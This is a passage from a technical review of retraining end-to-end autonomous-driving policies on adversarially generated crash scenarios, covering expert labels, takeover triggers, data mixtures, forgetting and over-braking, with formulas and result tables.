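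To determine $f$, RiskStage tries a grid of responses. Each response starts between the inserted car's launch and the impact, and adds an acceleration to the recorded drive. This acceleration ranges up to 9.43 metres per second squared in steps of 0.25, in directions 15° apart, and can move the ego vehicle up to 15 metres sideways. A response counts only if the ego vehicle stays on the road and within its motion limits, and doesn't hit the inserted car or anyone else.

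Xie and colleagues tested this guidance in 150 attempts across 50 scenes. One version of the search, which checked responses against the inserted car alone, produced 107 conflicts. Of these, 16 (15.0%) had no feasible response once road edges and other traffic were also considered. The full version produced 105 conflicts, of which one (1.0%) had no feasible response. Because the first version already checked solvability in part, a search with no such check might do worse than 15.0%. Part of the improvement is almost automatic, because the same grid of responses was used both to guide the search and to judge the result. The nearly unchanged number of conflicts is more informative.

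Mei and colleagues intervene earlier, by changing the program that generates the attacks. This program is a motion-forecasting network that produces 32 possible future paths for one background vehicle in a scene from Waymo's recordings. A rule-based expert then drives through the scene once for each path. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.

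The researchers then pair a solvable path $\tau_w$ with an unsolvable path $\tau_l$ from the same scene. If all 32 paths are unsolvable, they prefer one on which the expert gets further. They tune the generator on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{G(\tau_w)}{G_0(\tau_w)} - \log\frac{G(\tau_l)}{G_0(\tau_l)}\right]\right)$$

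where $G$ is the probability that the tuned generator gives to a path and $G_0$ is the original generator's probability. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, here 0.05, scales the comparison with the original. The loss falls when the tuned generator favours the solvable path over the unsolvable one more strongly than the original did.

The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.13%. The average minimum time-to-collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds and the paths remained about as varied, so the generator did not achieve this by proposing harmless traffic. The result supports this way of supplying solvable scenarios, but Mei and colleagues train their driving policy by reinforcement learning, so it does not show how well an imitation-trained policy would learn from such scenarios.

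### "Solvable" depends on the manoeuvres tried

By Mei and colleagues' formal definition, a scenario is solvable if at least one of all possible driving policies gets through it safely. Nobody can test all possible policies, so each method uses a substitute:

| Source | Who or what judges | Responses tried |
|---|---|---|
| Hanselmann and colleagues | Rule-based driver with the true state | The expert's own drive |
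| Rempe and colleagues | Optimiser | Paths that are likely under a learned traffic model |
| Xie and colleagues | Grid search | Speed changes and sideways moves relative to the recorded drive |
| Mei and colleagues | Rule-based driver that knows the other vehicles' future paths | The expert's own drive |
| Zhong and colleagues | Simulation of the next two seconds at most | Full braking, or a sideways shift of up to three metres with braking |

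Zhong and colleagues measured how much the choice of expert affects whether a crash appears avoidable. They took 7,226 moments from the last second before a driving policy's crashes and obtained a plan for each moment from two algorithmic experts. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that responds to most predicted collisions with full braking, produced a plan that avoided the crash in 55.1% of them. RoG-Expert, a modified version that can also steer around the danger, did so in 69.5%. RoG-Expert avoided the crash in more than a thousand moments where PDM-Lite did not.

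These percentages come from a simplified forecast, which the researchers call a rollout, and it errs in both directions. In another test, they ran the responses in the full CARLA simulator. When the rollout had found an escape, the ego vehicle still hit the other road user in 11.1% of cases. When the rollout had found none, the ego vehicle braked as hard as it could and hit the other road user in only 17.1% of cases. The rollout enlarges every vehicle's outline as a safety margin, which probably explains many of the collisions it wrongly predicted.

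A strict filter will therefore discard some scenarios that a better driver would survive. These scenarios are closest to the limit of what a car can do, and they may be among the most useful to learn from.

### Human, rule-based, planning and learned experts

A human driver can judge an unusual situation without a written rule for it. HG-DAgger (2019) relies on this judgment. A person watches the policy drive, takes control when the situation looks dangerous, and hands it back afterwards. Zhong and colleagues object that human interventions are expensive and hard to scale. An adversarial search can produce hundreds of scenarios after every round of retraining, and someone would have to drive each of them. Reaction time is also a problem, because many of these crashes leave less than a second for an effective response. In a simulator, developers can give the person more time by rewinding further,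 but the person then knows what is coming.

Rule-based experts require far fewer resources. PDM-Lite follows a precomputed route and forecasts the motion of other road users by assuming they will maintain their current steering and acceleration. If it predicts a collision with a moving road user, it usually sets the target speed to zero and stays on its path. It does not check whether braking will prevent the collision. Zhong and colleagues show a merge into slow traffic that PDM-Lite fails to complete safely but RoG-Expert handles by braking and shifting sideways.

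A path planner searches for a path instead of applying a fixed rule. Hybrid A*, which Theocharous and colleagues used to route their threat vehicles, could also plan the ego vehicle's escape. In its basic form, it treats obstacles as stationary. To plan around a moving car, the search must also include time, which makes it considerably larger.

RiskStage's labels come from a simpler planner, which Xie and colleagues call a pseudo-expert. Every half second it chooses a three-second path from a list. The list contains the recorded human drive, versions that follow the car ahead at 20–100% of the reference speed, and the escapes the search has already found. The planner rejects paths that leave the road or hit someone.

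Xie and colleagues choose the paths for a whole scenario together, and one of their priorities is to change the avoidance decision as rarely as possible. Otherwise, one label might be a path to the left of an obstacle in the middle of the lane, and the next, from nearly the same position, a path to the right. A policy that fits both as closely as it can may then plan a path between them, into the obstacle.

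The pseudo-expert's labels never start from a position that the policy has reached through its own mistakes, because RiskStage renders the camera images from positions on the recorded human drive. Better planning would not remove this drawback.

In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also use learned experts, mostly separately trained reinforcement-learning policies, in their driving experiments. For a test with two long routes, they trained one expert on each. Training an expert saves the work of writing rules, but the expert may share the weaknesses of the policy it is supposed to correct. In adversarial versions of Waymo scenes, a standard reinforcement-learning policy collided in 39.2% of the scenarios it had trained on, so training to convergence does not guarantee a reliable expert in an emergency.

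Hu and colleagues' method, SAGE-RL, reduces the influence of doubtful labels. It weights each expert action by

$$\omega = \exp\big(Q(s, a^{\text{expert}}) - Q(s, a^{\text{policy}})\big)$$

where $Q$ is a learned estimate of the long-term reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the expert's action has an estimated value one unit higher than the policy's, the label counts 2.7 times as much as it would with equal values. If it is one unit lower, the label counts about 0.37 times as much. The safeguard is only as good as the estimate, which has the least data to learn from in rare emergencies.

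The rule-based experts have published error rates, and these depend heavily on where the researchers measure them:

| Expert | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes with staged hazards | Succeeds on 92.3% of routes |
| RoG-Expert | Bench2Drive | Succeeds on 81.8% of routes |
| KING's expert | 82 routes through junctions with dense traffic | Collides on 3.7% |
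| PDM-Lite | Last second before a policy's crash | Plan avoids the crash in 55.1% of moments |
| RoG-Expert | Last second before a policy's crash | Plan avoids the crash in 69.5% of moments |

KING's expert collided on three of the 82 routes (3.7%), compared with about 17.5% for the two policies trained to imitate it. However, the expert drives these routes from the beginning, so it can avoid getting into dangerous positions. In the retraining loop, an expert may have to take over after the policy has already put the car in one, and PDM-Lite's plan fails almost half the time in such cases. Developers who use an expert's benchmark score to estimate the accuracy of its emergency labels will therefore greatly overestimate that accuracy.

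RoG-Expert has more manoeuvres to choose from and finds more ways to escape just before a crash, but it drives worse over whole routes, partly because Zhong and colleagues withhold information from it.

### Labels that depend on what the policy cannot see

SimLingo's front camera has a horizontal field of view of 110°. If a car approaches a junction from the side, outside that view, a privileged expert brakes because it has access to the car's position. The resulting training pair matches an image of an empty junction with an instruction to stop.

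Supervised learning cannot extract the intended lesson from such a pair. With a loss based on absolute differences, like SimLingo's, the best output for a given image is the median of all the labels attached to images that look the same:

$$\pi^*(o) = \operatorname{median}\big(y \mid o\big)$$

Suppose the training data contains 100 indistinguishable pictures of a junction that looks empty. If a hidden car is approaching in five of them, the median label is to drive on, and the five braking labels have no effect. If a hidden car is approaching in sixty, the median label is to brake, and the policy stops at every junction that looks like this, whether or not anything is coming. An adversarial search makes the second case more likely because it fills the training data with dangerous situations. The resulting policy would have fewer collisions but would brake unnecessarily far too often.

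To avoid such labels, Zhong and colleagues let RoG-Expert plan only around road users within the policy's field of view, an idea from an earlier method called LEAD. They also discard labels from before a crash if the road user responsible was not visible at the time. During a lane change, for example, the car that the policy hits may be out of view two seconds before the crash. They keep the recordings of what the expert does after the crash, because the policy can learn from them how to recover.

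Without the restricted view, the retrained policy's success rate on Bench2Drive was 2.9 percentage points lower. The comparison used one trained model per version, and repeated training of the full method gave a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the benefit is plausible but not firmly established. The result suggests that an expert that drives worse can teach the policy better if the policy can see the reasons for the expert's actions.

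A car with only a front camera cannot see an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, and Zhong and colleagues exclude five such failures from their analysis of SimLingo's errors. Restricting the expert by camera angle alone would not account for a pedestrian behind a parked van, who is within the angle but hidden from view.

An expert can also have privileged information about how other vehicles move. AIM-BEV's input grid shows where other vehicles are but has no channel for their speed, whereas KING's expert solves scenarios by accurately forecasting how those vehicles will move. Mei and colleagues' expert reads the other vehicles' actual future paths, so it can brake for a cut-in before the other car has begun to turn. A policy trained to copy that response would have to guess when to brake, unless something else in the scene indicated the cut-in. Mei and colleagues use this expert only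 to judge whether scenarios are solvable. Its access to future paths makes that judgement too generous, but doesn't add labels to the training data that the policy couldn't infer from its input.

### Prevention before the takeover, recovery after it

When an expert takes over from the policy during a simulated drive, the policy can learn different things from the driving before and after the takeover. The expert's plan for each moment when the policy was heading toward a failure shows how to prevent it, and the recording of the expert's driving after the takeover shows how to recover.

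HG-DAgger records how a human expert recovers after taking over from the policy. TakeAD, a 2026 method that Zhong and colleagues describe, does mostly the same without a human. Its expert takes over when a collision seems likely or when the expert's plan differs too much from the policy's. TakeVLA, also from 2026, keeps the moments before the takeover as well and attaches short verbal warnings to them, such as "decelerate". It then refines the policy by reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues consider these warnings too coarse because the same word applies to a car that needs to slow down slightly and to one that must brake hard and steer, so it doesn't specify the path or speed the policy should have chosen.

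SAGE-RL decides on a takeover by comparing two computed numbers. The first, which Hu and colleagues call fear, combines the predicted probability of a safety violation $\hat c$ with the uncertainty of the prediction $\hat\sigma$:

$$F = \beta\,\hat c + (1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma$$

Fear and curiosity both come from a group of networks that forecast the next few steps. Curiosity is the difference between the forecast and what the car then observes. Greater curiosity lowers the fear threshold, so the expert takes over at a lower predicted risk in unfamiliar surroundings than in familiar ones. The expert then keeps control for a short time so that the two drivers do not alternate from frame to frame.

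Hu and colleagues tested this in adversarial traffic, which is closer to the retraining loop than experiments with preset routes. On 100 adversarial Waymo scenarios held out from training, the policy trained with takeovers collided in 13.2%, compared with 43.8% for a standard reinforcement-learning policy and 29.0% for FNI-RL, an earlier method that also uses a predicted danger signal. Hu and colleagues' method also penalises fear during reinforcement learning, and the comparison does not separate the effect of that penalty from the effect of imitating the expert. The takeover rule also relies on learned forecasting networks, which may be wrong in the unfamiliar situations that matter most.

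### RoG-DAgger: takeover when braking is no longer enough

Zhong and colleagues' method, RoG-DAgger, bases the decision on whether the ego vehicle can still escape. It runs SimLingo through CARLA twice. In the first run, the expert takes over only after a collision or another violation such as leaving the lane or running a red light. The researchers keep the two seconds before the failure, with the expert's plan as the label for each frame, and two seconds of recovery. In the second run, the expert takes over before the predicted crash, and the researchers keep only the two seconds after the takeover. The runs must be separate because an early takeover would prevent the failures that the first run collects. In both runs, the expert also takes over if the car stands still too long without reason.

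Both the labels and the takeovers depend on the rollout, a short forecast that starts from the current positions and speeds and usually covers two seconds. A bicycle model moves the ego vehicle along a candidate plan, using the same steering and braking controllers that drive the car in the simulator. The other road users continue as they are, without reacting. Across 5,362 moments before actual collisions in the simulator, the forecast time to impact was off by 0.18 seconds on average.

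When PDM-Lite predicts a collision and wants to brake, the method proceeds as follows:

1. It simulates full braking on the current path. If this prevents the crash, braking is the label.
2. If it does not, the method shifts the part of the path around the predicted impact sideways, away from the direction in which the other road user is moving. The shift grows in steps of 20 centimetres up to three metres.
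3. Within a junction, it tries each shift with half the current speed as the target, then a quarter, then a full stop, because stopping in the middle of crossing traffic may be dangerous. Elsewhere it tries only a full stop.
4. The first plan that stays within the permitted lane area and avoids every forecast vehicle becomes the label. If there is none, the label is full braking on the original path.

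The method therefore tries at most 45 alternatives within a junction and 15 elsewhere. In the second run, the same calculation determines who drives:

| Full braking in the forecast | Other manoeuvres | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the crash | Not needed | The policy keeps control |
| Crash after 1 to 1.5 seconds | One works in two of four consecutive frames | The expert takes over |
| Crash within 1 second | One works | The expert takes over at once |
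| Crash within 1 second | None works | Emergency braking |

In an example with invented numbers, the ego vehicle enters a junction at 12 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs nine metres to stop. A slow car is crossing its lane. At a distance of 12 metres, the vehicle could still stop with three metres to spare, so the policy keeps control even though it is not braking. At 8.5 metres, full braking would end in a collision after 1.15 seconds, and the expert takes over if it repeatedly finds a way around the car. At 7.5 metres, the collision would come after 0.89 seconds, and the expert takes over if it finds a single successful plan.

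The policy can therefore get into difficulty before the expert takes over, at about the last moment when it can still help. RoG-Expert's plan avoided the collision in 95.4% of cases between 1.6 and 2 seconds before a crash, but in only 58.0% in the last 0.4 seconds. When Zhong and colleagues delayed the takeovers by 0.3 seconds, collisions with the road user that had triggered them rose from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over earlier than the rule requires brought no clear improvement.

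### How well the trigger picks its moments

Zhong and colleagues compared this rule with earlier ones by recording when each would have activated on the same drives, without letting any intervene. The drives contained 276 stretches that ended in a collision and 699 that did not. A rule scored a hit if it first activated in the last two seconds before a collision. Precision is the share of first activations before a collision that were hits, and recall is the share of collisions with a hit.

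| Trigger | Hits | Fired too early | Never fired | Precision | Recall | Fired without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy steers differently from the expert | 39 | 235 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 618 |
| Expert brakes, policy does not | 14 | 259 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 660 |
| Collision predicted at constant velocity | 138 | 133 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 416 |
| Braking no longer suffices (RoG-DAgger) | 180 | 40 | 56 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 204 |

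The two triggers based on disagreement fire almost everywhere. Competent drivers often steer or brake differently without being in danger, so a difference from the expert is weak evidence of an impending crash. The constant-velocity forecast does better, but it doesn't account for the car braking in time.

RoG-DAgger's trigger has a precision of 0.82, but this figure excludes drives without a collision. If those drives are included and all 204 activations in them are treated as false alarms, its precision falls to about 0.42. The precision of its closest rival, the constant-velocity forecast, falls from 0.51 to 0.20, so RoG-DAgger's trigger is still about twice as precise. Some of those activations may have been real near-misses, so the true precision of each trigger probably lies between its two figures.

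It also misses more often than the others. It never fired in 56 of the 276 stretches, or one in five, while each of the others missed at most five. Many of the misses involved sideways contact with roadside obstacles, such as an open car door that extends beyond the outline stored in the simulator. Other misses involved the car ahead, which the expert handles with a separate set of rules. The first data-collection run compensates because it waits for actual crashes and so records these failures too.

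### Better timing mattered more than a better expert

Zhong and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and retrained the policy. With the full method, the policy succeeded on 73.3% of Bench2Drive routes.

| Part removed | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The run with takeovers before the crash | −7.7 |
| Sideways shifts and additional target speeds | −5.6 |
| Labels from before the takeover | −5.6 |
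| The expert's restricted view | −2.9 |

Removing the second run also removes about 40% of the training samples, which could by itself explain the 7.7-point drop in success rate. To test this, the researchers trained the full method on a random subset of its data, the same size as the dataset without the second run. The success rate fell by only 1.5 points, so most of the 7.7-point drop must come from which situations the data contains.

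Labels from before the takeover make up less than a quarter of the newly collected samples, but removing them lowered performance by 5.6 points, and longer training recovered almost none of that. If the expert demonstrates only recovery, the data leaves out the second or two in which the policy could have avoided the problem, and much of the benefit is lost.

A further experiment tested the choice of expert separately from the timing of takeovers. Zhong and colleagues built a version of TakeVLA without its reinforcement-learning stage, using PDM-Lite as the expert and TakeVLA's own takeover rules. They then replaced PDM-Lite with RoG-Expert, which handles emergencies better, and changed nothing else. The driving score, which combines route progress with penalties for violations, went from 87.6 to 86.8 out of 100, a difference within the variation between training runs.

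They attribute this to TakeVLA's rules intervening too soon. The version with those rules collected about three times as many samples as RoG-DAgger on the same routes, but the expert often took control before the situation became critical. If the expert takes over while gentle braking is still enough, it has little need to show how to steer around a crossing car. The ablations fit this explanation, since the additional manoeuvres added 5.6 points when the expert took over late enough to need them.

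Late takeovers can also produce many examples of emergency braking, and a policy trained on them may learn to brake when it doesn't need to. About 11% of RoG-DAgger's new training samples come from cases in which the rollout found no escape and the car braked as hard as it could. The researchers removed the samples from this run that were followed by a collision, so the remaining ones are correct responses in which emergency braking worked.

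## Retraining without losing ordinary driving ability

Even when the expert responses are correct, a policy retrained on them may drive worse in ordinary traffic, or it may avoid collisions by braking whether or not there is danger. Developers can limit both problems by choosing the mix of training data, which parts of the network to retrain, and when to stop training.

### The supervised update

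For one observation, the L1 loss averages the absolute differences between the policy's planned waypoints and the expert's:

$$\ell(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(|\hat{x}_t - x_t| + |\hat{y}_t - y_t|\big)$$

Here $(\hat{x}_t, \hat{y}_t)$ is the planned position at waypoint $t$ and $(x_t, y_t)$ is the expert's. Retraining minimises the average of this loss over a mixture of regular and critical data:

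$$L(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{regular}}[\ell(\theta)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{critical}}[\ell(\theta)]$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of critical data. Each training step draws a batch of examples in these proportions and changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

In the cut-in example, the policy keeps its speed while the expert brakes to match the other car's. With a waypoint every half second, the positions along the road are:

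| Time ahead | Policy's plan | Expert's path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10.0 m | 9.25 m | 0.75 m |
| 1.0 s | 20.0 m | 17.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 30.0 m | 23.3 m | 6.7 m |
| 2.0 s | 40.0 m | 29.3 m | 10.7 m |

Neither path moves sideways, so the loss is the average of the four differences, about 5.27 metres. Suppose the policy's plan on an empty road is 10 centimetres too far left at every waypoint, which gives a loss of 0.10. If a quarter of the data is critical, the combined loss is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 5.27 = 1.39, and the cut-in accounts for 95% of it.

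The cut-in has much less influence on the update than that percentage suggests. The derivative of an absolute difference is +1 or −1 regardless of its size, so a waypoint ten metres off changes the plan no more than one ten centimetres off. With this loss, the influence of the critical data depends mainly on its share of the examples.

Published mixtures of ordinary and critical driving data vary widely. Theocharous and colleagues combined 100 ordinary nuScenes scenes with 100 of their generated scenes, so about 48% of the frames came from critical scenarios. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used 80% ordinary recordings. The other 20% included some danger-free simulated scenes, so dangerous scenes made up roughly 11–14% of the full mixture. The team kept each model's original loss because some of their models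 don't output waypoints in a form that suits the L1 loss.

### What developers retrain, and when they stop

Most of these studies leave part of the network unchanged, or "frozen":

| Source | Model | Frozen | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | UniAD | Image layers and the layers that build a top-down view | 0.00002 |
| Xie and colleagues | VAD | The first image layers | 0.00002 |
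| Xie and colleagues | DiffusionDrive | Nothing | 0.00003 |
| Theocharous and colleagues | UniAD, SparseDrive | All of perception | 0.00002 |
| Luo and colleagues | AutoVLA | Image encoder | 0.00001 |
| Luo and colleagues | ReCogDrive | Everything except the planner | 0.00001 |
| Luo and colleagues | LAW | Nothing | 0.000005 |

All of these models drive from camera images. Where the image layers remain trainable, they learn at a tenth of the listed rate.

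Freezing perception preserves the policy's ability to recognise cars and lanes, and prevents its vision from adapting to flaws in the simulated images. But retraining then cannot fix perception failures. If the policy crashes because it doesn't detect a half-hidden pedestrian, training the planner on new labels will not help it detect the pedestrian.

The output format can also limit what the planner learns. SparseDrive builds its plans from 18 template paths, six for each route command (left, straight and right). Theocharous and colleagues worried that these templates lacked evasive manoeuvres. They took the section of each expert path with the most sideways movement, sorted the sections into three clusters per command and added the cluster averages as nine new templates. Adding the templates alone made the model collide slightly more often, so the later improvement required retraining.

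A run produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters, often one after each epoch (a full pass through the training data). Luo and colleagues evaluate each one on 200 dangerous scenarios and 200 matched danger-free ones, none of which they use for training or for the final test. In open-loop training, they choose the checkpoint with the fewest planned collisions, subject to three main limits:

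- its error on ordinary recordings is at most 10% above the original model's;
- it brakes unnecessarily in at most 10% of the danger-free checks;
- it remains stopped in at least 70% of the checks in which the pedestrian is still in the way.

Once a checkpoint meets the limits, training ends after four epochs in a row without an improvement of at least one percentage point.

Xie and colleagues always used the last checkpoint after a fixed amount of training. This avoids choosing one that scored well by chance, but it may miss the best one. Theocharous and colleagues trained SparseDrive for five epochs and kept the checkpoint from the second, because closed-loop performance declined after that. The only closed-loop test they describe is NeuroNCAP, which they also use for their final results. If they used it to choose the checkpoint, those results are somewhat too favourable.

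### How much critical data to use

Xie and colleagues varied the share of adversarial data for three models while keeping the amount of training fixed. They drew samples from two versions of the nuScenes training set, one with the original scenes and one with cars the researchers had inserted. Both versions used simulated images, so the run with 0% adversarial data measures the effect of further training on such images without added danger.

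The researchers measured the models' open-loop collision rate on adversarial scenes not used for training, and their HD-Score in the HUGSIM simulator. The HD-Score multiplies the share of the route completed by a score for the quality of the plans. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Adversarial share | UniAD, collisions | VAD, collisions | DiffusionDrive, collisions | UniAD, HD-Score | VAD, HD-Score | DiffusionDrive, HD-Score |
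|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.3% | 21.4% | 19.1% | 0.331 | 0.185 | 0.297 |
| 25% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 17.9% | **0.413** | 0.221 | 0.306 |
| 50% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 0.377 | **0.245** | **0.348** |
| 75% | 17.0% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.295 |
| 100% | **16.9%** | **19.5%** | **16.7%** | 0.304 | 0.214 | 0.295 |

Open-loop collisions were lowest at 100% for all three models, but they fell by only about a tenth. The share of that reduction already achieved at 25% ranged from about half for DiffusionDrive to almost three-quarters for VAD. The "100%" label overstates the share of adversarial scenes, because the search found a usable attack in only 549 of the 700 training scenes and the researchers filled the remaining places with original scenes.

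In closed loop, the best results came with 25% or 50% adversarial data. The ten HUGSIM scenarios are original scenes without inserted attackers, so they mainly test ordinary driving. Training mostly on emergencies seems to have made UniAD's ordinary driving abrupt. At 100% adversarial data, its comfort score fell from 0.81 to 0.51, and its score for collision-free plans fell from 0.75 to 0.57. Excessive braking doesn't explain its lower overall score, because it completed more of the route than at 0% (54% against 46%).

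Ten scenarios are too few to establish a best ratio. A single scenario that changes from complete failure to complete success raises the average by 0.1, more than UniAD's gain from 0.331 to 0.413. Each ratio also had only one training run. If the ratio made no difference and each one were equally likely to score highest, all three models would still peak at 25% or 50% about one time in sixteen. The evidence favours a mixture over adversarial data alone, but it does not show whether 25% or 50% is better.

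### Forgetting

A driving policy uses the same parameters to plan in emergencies and in ordinary traffic, so a change that makes it brake for a cut-in also alters its plan on an empty road. If the training data contains no ordinary driving, nothing in the loss corrects this side effect.

The remedy with the clearest evidence is replay, or continuing to train on old data. Luo and colleagues retrained ReCogDrive for four rounds with different shares of ordinary recordings. In their dangerous scenes, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The collision-free rate is the share of planned paths that miss the pedestrian, measured from just before the pedestrian appears until the expert has nearly stopped.

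| Share of ordinary recordings | Collision-free rate | Change in error on ordinary recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.390 | – |
| 0% | 0.796 | +41.3% |
| 50% | 0.767 | +4.3% |
| 67% | 0.744 | +4.6% |
| 80% | 0.751 | +5.4% |

Drawing half the data from ordinary recordings eliminated almost all of the forgetting and lowered the collision-free rate by only three percentage points. A larger share did not help further. The run without ordinary recordings still included simulated scenes without danger, so these scenes were no substitute for real recordings.

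Replaying ordinary driving data during retraining doesn't always preserve ordinary driving ability. About half of SparseDrive's retraining data was ordinary and its perception was frozen, yet its average error three seconds ahead on the ordinary nuScenes test rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres. Theocharous and colleagues retrained UniAD on a similar mixture, and its error hardly changed, from 1.77 to 1.73 metres. The mixture alone therefore doesn't explain SparseDrive's decline. One possible cause is the nine templates added to SparseDrive, which allow it to select evasive paths in ordinary traffic too.

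This error measures the distance from a human driver's path, but a different path can be equally safe. SparseDrive's planned collisions on the ordinary test rose only from 0.23% to 0.34%. But an unnecessary detour of a metre is worse driving for a passenger.

A low learning rate limits how far each step moves the parameters, and early stopping limits the number of steps. SparseDrive performed best after two epochs, which supports early stopping. The evidence for low learning rates is weaker, because these studies use them without testing their effect separately.

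Luo and colleagues also tested whether a model forgets one emergency skill when it learns another. They took the models trained on hidden pedestrians and trained them to stop at stop signs, keeping pedestrian examples in the training data. ReCogDrive's collision-free rate with pedestrians fell only from 0.765 to 0.733, but it stopped correctly before the line in 36% of cases, compared with 67% for the original model trained on stop signs. AutoVLA showed the same pattern, stopping correctly in 60% of cases compared with 90%. A developer who adds one type of failure after another may therefore preserve the old skills but teach the new ones less well.

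### Over-braking

If every training scene with a parked van also contains a pedestrian who steps out from behind it, a policy can reduce its loss by braking for parked vans without recognising the pedestrian. Ordinary recordings may not correct this behaviour, because they contain few scenes similar enough to the dangerous ones.

Luo and colleagues address the problem with matched pairs of scenes. In both, the expert slows to 4 metres per second before it reaches the parked vehicle. In the dangerous version, the pedestrian becomes visible $d$ seconds before a collision would occur, when the car is $4d$ metres away. The expert covers two metres during a reaction time of half a second and aims to stop one metre short, which leaves $4d-3$ metres for braking. The required deceleration is therefore

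$$a = \frac{4^2}{2(4d-3)} = \frac{8}{4d-3}$$

or 1.6 metres per second squared at two seconds and 5.7 at 1.1 seconds. The danger-free version has the same road and the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian, and the expert drives on. Until the pedestrian appears, the images are identical. Only the pedestrian can tell the policy which response is right.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the danger-free partners from ReCogDrive's training data and kept everything else the same:

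| Measure | Before retraining | With matched scenes | Without matched scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-free rate in dangerous scenes | 0.390 | 0.751 | 0.944 |
| Progress in danger-free scenes | 0.884 | 0.669 | 0.224 |
| Plans that shorten when the pedestrian appears | 4.5% | 16.5% | 3.5% |
| Unnecessary braking in danger-free scenes | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Change in error on ordinary recordings | – | +5.4% | +3.6% |

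The model trained without matched scenes has far fewer collisions, but its plans in danger-free scenes cover only 22% of the expert's distance. At 4 metres per second, that is about 3.6 metres in four seconds instead of 16. The third row gives the share of plans that are more than a metre shorter when the pedestrian is present than at the same moment without the pedestrian. For this model the share is only 3.5%, because it avoids the pedestrian by braking at parked vehicles in general.

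The usual safeguards would probably have missed this problem. The model's error on ordinary recordings rose less than that of the model trained with matched scenes. Its rate of unnecessary braking was within the 10% limit for choosing a checkpoint, because that measure covers only the first half second of each plan. Only total progress in matched danger-free scenes showed the problem clearly.

Matched scenes reduced over-braking but did not eliminate it. Progress still fell from 0.884 to 0.669, and only about one plan in six became clearly shorter when the pedestrian appeared. Most of the safety gain came from slowing down before the parked vehicle, which the expert does in both versions of the scene. This is sensible because the vehicle may hide a pedestrian, but a policy that relies on it may still fail when a pedestrian appears somewhere less predictable.

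Faulty images can produce the same habit. Luo and colleagues normally discard a scene if the pedestrian appears at the wrong time, is too small in the image or is not recognised by a separate detector. When they left out these checks, the collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.804, but progress in danger-free scenes fell from 0.669 to 0.615. As with hidden cars, the expert may brake for something the policy cannot see clearly in the image.

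LAW is the extreme case. Before retraining, 96.7% of its plans in the dangerous scenes were collision-free. In closed loop it hit no pedestrians, but it barely moved and so never got past the danger point. Open-loop retraining raised its progress in danger-free scenes from 0.113 to 0.872 but lowered its collision-free rate to 79.1%, so a developer who considered only collisions would have rejected the improvement.

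### Imitation compared with reward-based retraining

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to retrain a policy on failures. *World Engine* (2026) tests this approach on nuPlan recordings and on a production driving system from Huawei.

The researchers had a trained model plan a path through each recorded scene and selected the scenes in which it would have crashed or left the road. They reconstructed these scenes in a simulator and generated variants. In some variants, they gave a nearby vehicle a destination within a metre or two of the ego vehicle's, so that the two were likely to conflict. Unlike adversarial scenario search, this method does not use an optimiser to adjust the traffic until the policy fails.

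The reward for each step of the drive is

$$r = r_{\text{col}}\; r_{\text{road}}\;\frac{5\,r_{\text{prog}} + 5\,r_{\text{ttc}} + 2\,r_{\text{comf}}}{12}$$

The factor $r_{\text{col}}$ is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with a moving road user, and $r_{\text{road}}$ is 0 if it leaves the road. If either factor is 0, the whole reward is 0. The remaining terms measure progress along the route, whether the time-to-collision exceeds one second, and comfort.

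In the cut-in example, a plan that hits the other car scores 0. Hard braking that keeps a safe gap and achieves 70% of the possible progress scores (3.5 + 5 + 0)/12 = 0.71, even though it is uncomfortable. On an empty road, standing still scores 7/12 = 0.58, while a smooth drive with full progress scores 1. The reward therefore explicitly penalizes over-braking. In imitation learning, the policy learns to avoid over-braking only from examples in which the expert keeps driving.

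To limit forgetting, training maximises the total reward minus a penalty for departing from the original policy:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t - \lambda \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid o_t)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the original policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. The researchers also mix in ordinary recordings, as in supervised retraining.

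Imitation requires a correct response to each failure, while retraining with a reward function requires no expert but needs a reward that captures what matters and a simulator that can show the consequences of many different actions. Reward-based retraining can also produce a policy that drives better than the expert. A policy that perfectly imitates PDM-Lite brakes where PDM-Lite brakes, even when steering would have prevented the crash. Reward-based retraining can teach the policy to steer instead, provided that the policy tries steering at some point.

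The nuPlan experiment includes both kinds of training. Its closed-loop test uses 288 difficult four-second scenes. A run succeeds if the car neither collides nor leaves the road.

| Training after the base model | Open-loop score, ordinary scenes | Closed-loop success | Closed-loop progress | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Supervised, difficult recordings | 87.5 | 74.5% | 47.6 | 61.9 |
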